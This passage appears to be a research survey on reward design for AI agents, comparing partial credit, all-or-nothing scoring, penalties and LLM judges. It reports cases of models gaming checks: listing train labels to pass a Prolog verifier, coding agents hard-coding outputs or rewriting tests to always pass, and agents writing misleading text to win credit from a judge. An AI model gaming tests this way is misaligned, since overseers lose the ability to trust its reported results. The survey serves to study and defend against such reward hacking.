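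To catch padding, the benchmark also counts responses that include every correct item plus at least one wrong one, which Gupta and colleagues call the hedging failure. The table gives the published rates for six of the ten systems they tested, all from 2025. The last column gives the padded responses as a share of all responses that found every correct item.

| System | Exactly right | Right plus extras | Extras among complete responses | F1 |
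|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 13% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 11% | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 6.6% | 10% | 73.2 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 21% | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.9% | 5.9% | 19% | 43.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8% | 1.9% | 13% | 22.2 |

The weakest system appears to add the fewest extra answers only because it rarely finds every correct item. Among responses that did find every correct item, 10% to 21% also included extras, with no clear trend by system ability. The true rate of padding is higher, because a response that misses one correct item and adds a wrong one is counted as partly correct instead.

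The benchmark shows that agents add wrong items, but not that they do so to be safe. The paper describes agents that give many low-confidence answers to boost recall, but its scores don't measure confidence. Some of its examples have other causes. One agent, asked to list the botanists in an archive who never held a certain professorship, found the botanists but didn't apply the condition. Listing Pluto among the planets is a classification mistake. Naming both Brazil and Italy for the World Cup looks more like hedging, and the benchmark counts that response as a failure because the question has a single answer.

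These results are also weak evidence of what agents learn from partial credit, because they come from finished products whose training rewards are unknown. They still matter for training because F1 over sets is an obvious reward for such tasks. F1 remains a standard measure, and *FALCA* (2026), which trains search agents with reinforcement learning, reports it on this benchmark.

### One slot, a price or a stricter judge

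A designer who wants a single answer can ask for it in a fixed place and ignore everything else. *Harness-1* (2026) has the agent end with one line for its final answer. A judge then extracts the exact answer, or records that there is none, before comparing it with the reference. An agent therefore gets no credit for a name mentioned in passing, but it can still write two names on the line, so the comparison must also reject lists.

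Exact match does that, but it loses a lot of training signal. Wan and colleagues list correct answers that earned nothing even under the more lenient F1, such as "Second" when the reference was "2", and "56,000" when it was "56000". Normalization that deleted commas would have fixed the "56,000" case. Exact match also counts these answers as failures in training.

Another remedy is to penalize every wrong item. If a correct item adds 1 to the score and a wrong one subtracts c, including an item with probability p of being correct raises the expected score when p is above c/(1 + c). Unlike the threshold under F1, this one doesn't fall when the rest of the list is poor, which suits questions with many answers.

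Choosing c is difficult. With c = 1, an item must be more than 50% likely to be worth naming, so an agent with candidates at 40%, 30% and 20% does best to give no answer. With c = 0.25, the threshold is 20%, and the agent names the top two. It names only the best candidate if c is between about 0.43 and 0.67, but with c in that range it would give no answer to a question where its best candidate has a 25% chance. A designer can add a penalty for not answering, as Xu, Lu and colleagues did, but must then balance the two penalties. Precision-weighted F-scores have a milder version of the problem. In the example with ten correct items, of which the agent is certain of six, F0.5 makes the agent leave out any item that is less than about 71% likely.

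A language model judge can accept different wordings of an answer and still reject lists of answers, if instructed to. The judge for *DeepSearchQA* must write down every item in the response that isn't in the reference. By contrast, the judge in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) must decide whether the answer means the same as at least one accepted reference, and its instructions don't mention answers with several candidates. A lenient judge could therefore accept a list because it contains a correct answer.

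Wan and colleagues trained much better agents when they replaced F1 with a judge as the reward, with three runs for each reward. The judge was a small, cheap model that agreed with a stronger one on 97.6% of 1,176 answers. Checking a short answer against a reference is much easier than grading medical advice, so such a judge may be good enough. But the agreement was measured on a fixed set of answers, and over many training steps an agent could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

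In *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025), the reward gave partial credit when the agent's reasoning mentioned the right intermediate names. When a language model checked for the names, the agent learned to write long, plausible passages that contained none of them but misled the model into giving credit. The researchers went back to exact string matching. That check still looks for names anywhere in a long text, so in principle an agent could earn credit by listing many names, just as it could list many answers when a response only has to contain the correct one.

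Judges also take time and computing power to run. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a 32-billion-parameter judge to score 512 attempts at every training step, and keeps a stronger one for evaluation. The judge gives partial credit for partly correct lists, but only if the agent gives an explicit final answer and makes at least two successful tool calls. The agent can't earn credit without searching, but it can still gain by padding a list unless the judge subtracts enough for wrong items.

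## How all-or-nothing scoring is gamed

All-or-nothing scoring removes the reward for padding a list or stopping after the easy parts, but it gives full reward to any wrong answer that the verifier accepts. DeepCoder uses it partly to keep the model from hard-coding answers to tests. This works as long as hard-coding every answer is harder than solving the problem, but in some tasks hard-coding is far easier.

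### Naming the trains instead of finding the rule

One such task is a puzzle about trains. The prompt gives the direction of several trains, east or west, and the color and length of each of their cars. The model must write the shortest rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car", in the logic programming language Prolog. The verifier runs the rule and checks that it labels all of the eastbound trains, and none of the westbound ones, as eastbound.

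Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that some models listed the answers instead of giving a rule ("train0 goes east, train1 goes east", and so on). The verifier accepted these lists because they give every train the right label. The prompt contains all the labels, so a complete list takes no more reasoning than a partial one, and requiring every label to be right doesn't prevent this shortcut.

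The researchers gave each model 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. These are some of the results:

| Model | Found a real rule | Listed labels, all 1,000 tasks | Listed labels, hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 79.5% | 83 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 67.8% | 32 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 54.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 47.0% | 368 | 184 |
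| OLMo-3.1 32B | 38.5% | 13 | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 45.0% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.2% | 0 | 0 |

Listing labels seems to be a fallback for tasks a model can't solve. In the hardest tier, GPT-5 nano found a real rule in 3% of tasks and listed labels in 74%.

Only models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks listed labels, and Helff and colleagues conclude that this training causes the habit. It isn't enough by itself, since two OLMo-3 models in their table had this training and never listed labels. Their lab, AIML-TUDA in Darmstadt, later published a larger count, the *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which covers 56 combinations of model and effort setting. Thirty of them produced no lists, and OpenAI's models produced 1,111 of the 1,143 lists found. The habit probably also depends on details of a developer's training, such as which verifiers it uses.

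The larger count also complicates the paper's finding that more reasoning effort leads to more lists. GPT-5 nano produced 70 lists at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high. The open model GPT-OSS 120B produced 4, 57 and 11.

Some answers disguised the list as a rule that a train goes east if it contains one of several named cars. Helff and colleagues worry that training rewards models for concealing the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the prompt requires a rule in a fixed form, and a disguised list has that form.

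### Renaming the trains

To catch these lists, the researchers devised Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, which checks the same answer both on the original task and on a copy with every train and car renamed. Colors, lengths and other properties stay the same.

Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A copy of the puzzle renames them t1 and t2. The rule "a train goes east if it has a red car" still sorts both correctly, but the answer "train0 goes east" fails because the copy has no train0. An answer that passes on the original and fails on the copy counts as a shortcut. The test uses only the answer, so it works on models whose developers keep the weights and reasoning private.

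All-or-nothing scoring does better than partial credit here. Prolog treats whatever it can't derive as false, so the list labels every train in the copy as westbound. Half the trains in each task are westbound, so the list would earn half credit if the reward were the share of trains labeled correctly, and nothing under a binary reward.

Renaming doesn't catch every bad answer. If all the eastbound trains happen to have a short car, a rule about short cars passes both checks even if the true rule is about color, and only testing it on new trains would reveal the error.

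### The renaming check during training

Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each, one with the original verifier and the other with the renaming check. The settings were otherwise the same, with a maximum reward of 10. The researchers tracked both scores in both runs.

With the original verifier, the scores on the original names and the renamed copies rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original names kept climbing while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero. Since the runs differed only in the verifier, this is good evidence that a model can learn the shortcut from training with a weak verifier, though it comes from one run of each kind on one small model.

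The paper doesn't specify whether the training reward was binary or graded. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge that comes with the tasks, which reports both a pass or fail for the whole task and the share of trains labeled correctly. Either reward creates an incentive to list, because a complete list earns the maximum. But the share of lists implied by a gap of 3.5 points depends on which reward was used. If the reward was binary, about 35% of the answers at the end were lists. If it was the share of correct labels, a list lost only half its reward on the renamed copy, so about 70% of the answers were lists.

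The lab later combined the renaming check with partial credit. According to the model card for AIML-TUDA's *OlmoLogic 7B Think*, a rule that labels no more than half the trains correctly earns nothing, which removes the half credit that a list would otherwise keep. Above that level the reward rises steeply, from 0.26 of the maximum at 80% accuracy to 0.74 at 95%. (The card says the reward follows the fourth power of accuracy, but these figures fit the sixth.) A partly correct rule can earn at most 9.0 points and a fully correct one at least 9.5. The model scored 45.1 on the train tasks, compared with 15.1 for a version of OLMo-3 that hadn't been trained on them.

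A developer can also look for such gaps before training a model. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes feeding the verifier faulty answers to see which ones it accepts.

### Coding agents that can see the tests

*EvilGenie* measures how often fully trained coding agents take shortcuts of this kind. It gives an agent a folder containing a hard contest problem, a file for the solution, a file of test cases and a script that runs them, all of which the agent can read and edit. The benchmark has 154 problems, nine of which have faulty tests that contradict the problem or accept only one of several valid answers.

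Besides hard-coded answers, the researchers counted heuristic solutions, which pass many of the tests without solving the general problem. For instance, a program might compute small cases and return a fixed value for large ones.

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
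| Heuristic solution, 145 sound problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Hard-coded answers, 9 problems with faulty tests | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

The Claude agent's results give a rough estimate of how many shortcuts all-or-nothing scoring would catch. The agent submitted 33 shortcuts on the sound problems, 3 hard-coded and 30 heuristic. Of these, 26 failed at least one visible test, so they would earn nothing under a binary reward but credit for each test they passed under a pass-rate reward. The other seven passed all the visible tests and would earn full marks under either reward.

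The researchers had also set aside up to 30% of each problem's tests, at most ten, without telling the agents. Four of the seven failed these hidden tests, while the other three, all heuristic solutions, passed. Across all three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and four of those were false alarms, honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case.

A language model that read the problem and the code did better. On the sound problems, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But people reviewed mainly the submissions that some automatic method had flagged, so a shortcut that every method missed would not be counted.

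When a test is faulty, a binary reward can give a correct program no credit, as in the contest runs with noisy tests, while a program that hard-codes the wrong output the test expects can earn 1. Under a pass-rate reward, hard-coding that output would gain only one test's worth of credit.

The study also ran newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in a single shared setup. It found no clear trend in cheating over time across developers. Anthropic's reasoning models did cheat less with each release, though they may now cheat only on problems harder than those in this benchmark.

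### How cheating starts and spreads

The agents in *EvilGenie* were finished products, so their shortcuts could have come from any stage of training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task for following the behavior from the start of training. The model must combine several numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and can change both.

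The model gets a reward of 1 if the test passes and 0 if it doesn't, plus a small reward for formatting. The researchers separately check whether the arithmetic is right, but this check doesn't affect the reward. An answer that passes the test with wrong arithmetic counts as a cheat.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning with GRPO, only two learned to cheat, while the others got better at the puzzle. The researchers then tried having the models imitate 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of these solutions were cheats that o4-mini had produced unprompted, usually when it couldn't find an answer. These cheats passed a common quality filter that keeps every solution whose test passes.

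After this imitation stage, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B quickly went from no cheating to cheating on 96% of puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, so the examples of cheating don't affect every model. When the researchers removed those examples from the imitation data and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

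The imitation data also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B replaced the test with one that always passes, while a smaller model that learned to cheat without imitation changed the target to a number it could reach.

To see whether the habit carried over to ordinary programming problems, the researchers tested the trained models on HumanEval with up to three tests visible. They measured what share of the programs that passed the visible tests were cheats, as judged by a language model.

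| Model | Before training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 38% |

On HumanEval the models typically copied the expected outputs from the visible tests, a different trick from the one they had practised. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general tendency to exploit rewards. The judge's agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a tenfold rise is hard to attribute to the judge's errors.

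The researchers reduced cheating by lowering the training reward for a detected cheat from 1 to 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25, and lower rewards worked better. Even at 0.25, a cheat gets more reward than an honest failure, so honest attempts get more on average only if they succeed more than a quarter of the time. At 0.75 they would have to succeed more than three quarters of the time, which the best honest model barely did. The 0.25 reward also cut cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. In this task a cheat always involves editing a file, so a simple comparison of files can detect it, but that check would miss hard-coded answers.

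### Guesses that cost nothing

A model can also earn an all-or-nothing reward by luck. Since "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, guessing can't lower its score.

Whether partial credit makes guessing more rewarding depends on the number of parts. With ten yes-or-no questions, random guesses earn 0.5 on average under graded scoring, but under all-or-nothing scoring they earn the reward only once in 1,024 tries on average. With a single question, the two rewards are identical and neither penalizes guessing. All-or-nothing scoring prevents a model from earning reward for only the easy parts, but a model can still exploit weak tests or guess blindly.

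Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that benchmarks should charge for wrong answers. If "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c, answering pays when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), the same threshold as for adding an item to a list. Setting c = t/(1 − t) makes that threshold equal to t. For t = 0.75 the charge is 3. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 on average, and one that is 70% likely earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this target, which actually corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

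*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench, penalize wrong answers according to a confidence target t and state that target in the instructions. A model then does best at every target by estimating its chance of being right and answering only if that chance exceeds t. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also concludes that binary grading favors guessing. It adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so training models on their judgments also encourages guessing.

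A penalty for wrong answers that works well in a test may work less well in training. Subtracting t/(1 − t) for an error gives a model the same incentives as subtracting nothing and giving t for "I don't know", so the penalty is a form of partial credit for a safe response. Like the credit for the two easy parts in the three-part task, it can teach a model to give up. At t = 0.75, a question that the model answers correctly 30% of the time scores −1.8 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so training would discourage the model from attempting it. The small reward for wrong answers that kept some search agents answering had the opposite purpose.

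GRPO can also distort the confidence target. If one response in a group attempts an answer and all the others abstain, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels the size of the penalty. In a group of four, the attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 if it is right and −1.73 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. Training then favors the attempt whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever target the designer chose. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it would keep the intended target.

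TruthRL used GRPO with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which is meant to make a model answer only when it is more than 50% confident. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that a fixed penalty gives a model only one trade-off between accuracy and the number of questions it answers. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. The method in the 2026 paper lets users set the confidence target for a single model, and it largely preserved the model's general abilities.

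*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) directly rewards models for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.
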